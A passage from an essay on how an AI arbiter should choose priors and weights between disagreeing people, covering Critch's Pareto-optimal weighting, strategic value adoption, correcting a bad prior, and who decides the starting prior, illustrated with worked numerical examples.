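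A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's wishes can't carry out this policy. Critch shows that a Pareto optimal machine must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and must shift its priorities towards whoever predicts its observations better. After an observation o, it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two people gave to o, and the remaining terms are how much utility each now expects for themselves.

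If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake shifts them to 9 to 1. Three independent events that Alice thought were each 90 percent likely and Bob thought were each 10 percent likely shift them to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, to 1, leaving Bob with about 0.14 percent of the total weight. Desai, Critch and Russell prove a version of the same result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and build a simple agent that settles bets in this way.

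Someone might happily accept such a bargain and bitterly regret it later. A community that is very confident in its beliefs could lose almost all its influence after three surprises, even on matters unrelated to those surprises, and the people who lose it may be the children of those who made the bet.

Alice and Bob both like the bet only because they disagree about the colour of the cake. For any single probability of red, the bet gives them an expected total of 30, compared with 40 from splitting the cake, so at least one of them would get less than 20 in expectation. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", because people support the same policy for contradictory reasons. An arbiter can respect Alice's and Bob's judgement by letting them bet, but it can't claim that the bet is good for both on any shared view of the facts.

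Ana and Ben could likewise agree on a policy for contradictory reasons. Each might welcome a strict rule against unyielding demands, believing that nearly all the fanatics are on the other side. If both are wrong about their own side, the rule will hurt both in ways neither expected.

Critch doesn't claim to have a complete method. The parties still have to bargain over the starting weights, because a policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto optimal. His result also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and no longer change their own in response. He notes that people might misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions matter to them, and leaves that problem to future work.

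### When caring looks like believing

Even an AI that could detect every lie might misjudge someone's prior, because different combinations of probabilities and values can lead to the same choices. Suppose someone thinks a coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. In every choice, they weigh heads against tails at 0.5 × 9 to 0.5 × 1, or 9 to 1. Someone who cares equally about both cases but is 90 percent sure of heads uses the same ratio, so the two would accept all the same bets.

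Forethought gives an example of such a deal. One person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. She weighs the two cases at 0.1 × 100 to 0.9 × 1, as if she were about 92 percent sure of the theory. She gives up some of her resources if the theory is wrong in return for all of the other person's resources if it is right. An observer who saw only the trade might think she firmly believed the theory.

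This gives Ben another way to adopt values strategically. Suppose he and Ana both believe that q is 0.2, and the arbiter infers their priors from their choices and averages them. Ben comes to care three times as much about outcomes in a world where he is a genuine holder. He then weighs the two cases at 0.2 × 3 to 0.8 × 1, so he chooses as if q were about 0.43. The average rises from 0.2 to 0.314, so the arbiter concedes.

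Ben hasn't lied, and he still believes that q is 0.2. The arbiter may have ignored his new values when it decided how much his share was worth, but they still affected its estimate of his prior. To prevent this, it would have to estimate what he believed before he had any reason to change his values, or read his beliefs directly instead of inferring them from his choices. The trick fails only when he gives an outcome a probability of zero, because caring more about that outcome then doesn't change his choices.

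### Correcting a bad prior

Whichever method the builders choose, the prior may be badly wrong. An AI that never revised it could end up like the agent in Demski's Lizard World, which keeps acting to please imaginary lizards after it has learned that it lives on Earth.

One reply is that a sensible prior would give the lizards almost no weight, and that for every imaginary world that rewards a policy there may be another that punishes it. Demski grants that some of these possibilities would cancel out but doubts that all would. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will probably include some strange possibilities that affect its choices.

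He also considers a case in which people want an AI to use their own prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the AI could find out. If following the wrong one would be a catastrophe by the standards of the right one, they would want the AI to learn which is right rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two.

Suppose the arbiter's builders think q is either 0.05 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average is 0.325, so the arbiter concedes. If q is really 0.05, refusing would have scored about 0.24 and conceding only 0.16. To be fair to one person in twenty, an arbiter that could never revise its prior would reward everyone who adopted the demand.

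The arbiter may also have trouble discovering this mistake. Once it concedes, every ordinary Ben adopts the demand, so everyone it meets seems intransigent, with no obvious sign that most are converts. If it refuses, only genuine holders keep the demand, and it can count them. An arbiter that wants to learn q should therefore start by refusing, even though this harms the genuine holders it meets during the trial. However, a movement that knew about the trial could persuade its members to hold the demand until the trial ended.

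Every way of revising the prior that the builders allow gives people something new to influence. If surveys can change it, movements will try to influence the surveys. If a committee can change it, they will lobby the committee, and if new moral arguments can, they will pay people to write them. Kokotajlo raised the same difficulty about open-minded updatelessness.

Regular reviews don't avoid the problem. Forethought points out that the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier for countries to sign. It also warns that parties who expect to renegotiate may race for the strongest bargaining position beforehand. If the arbiter held regular reviews, each review date would be another cut-off date, and parties would have the same reason to adopt values just before it.

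The builders could instead allow only evidence that nobody can now influence, such as records from before the policy was public. This works best for estimating how common certain values were and worst for moral ideas that nobody had thought of by then.

### Who decides how to decide?

The parties would need a prior before they could bargain over which prior to use, even though such a bargain might seem the fairest way to choose one. To apply the Nash solution, the AI has to know how much each party expects to gain from each possible prior. That depends on how likely each party is to face a genuine holder or a convert, which is exactly what the parties disagree about. Choosing a prior for this bargain might then require another bargain.

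They would also need a disagreement point, which specifies what the AI does until they agree on a prior. This default largely determines the outcome. If the AI serves whatever values it finds, an ordinary Ben can expect to get 0.8 by converting, so he will reject any prior below the threshold. If the AI splits everything evenly, Ana will reject any prior above the threshold.

In practice, someone will end the regress by deciding. The builders might choose a number and publish their reasons. The choice would be arbitrary in a sense, but no more so than many laws, and people could at least know the number before they decided what to value. Agreement among everyone affected would be better, because it would need no further prior to justify it. But requiring unanimity would give each person a veto, and those with unyielding values would be the most willing to use it.

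The AI could also look for a policy that doesn't depend on the disputed number. The arbiter's lottery comes close, because by the arbiter's own score, the best probability of giving an intransigent Ben his 0.8 is just under 0.625 for every value of q above zero. Ana and Ben would then have no reason to fight over how common genuine holders are, even if they disagreed completely.

The value of q matters again, but much less, if people lose something by changing their values. If an ordinary Ben loses 0.1 by converting, the best probability is just under 0.75 when q is 0.2 and about 0.69 when q is 0.5. Against an intransigent Ben, Ana would then expect about 0.40 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so the dispute over q would make a difference of 0.05 to her instead of 0.3. The parties could also argue about how hard it is for people to change.

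The lottery still can't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with the valley. If the arbiter makes an exception for such people, an ordinary Ben has a reason to adopt that belief along with the demand. The arbiter then has to either refuse everyone who rejects lotteries or concede to all of them, and that choice requires an estimate of how many would have rejected lotteries without the exception.
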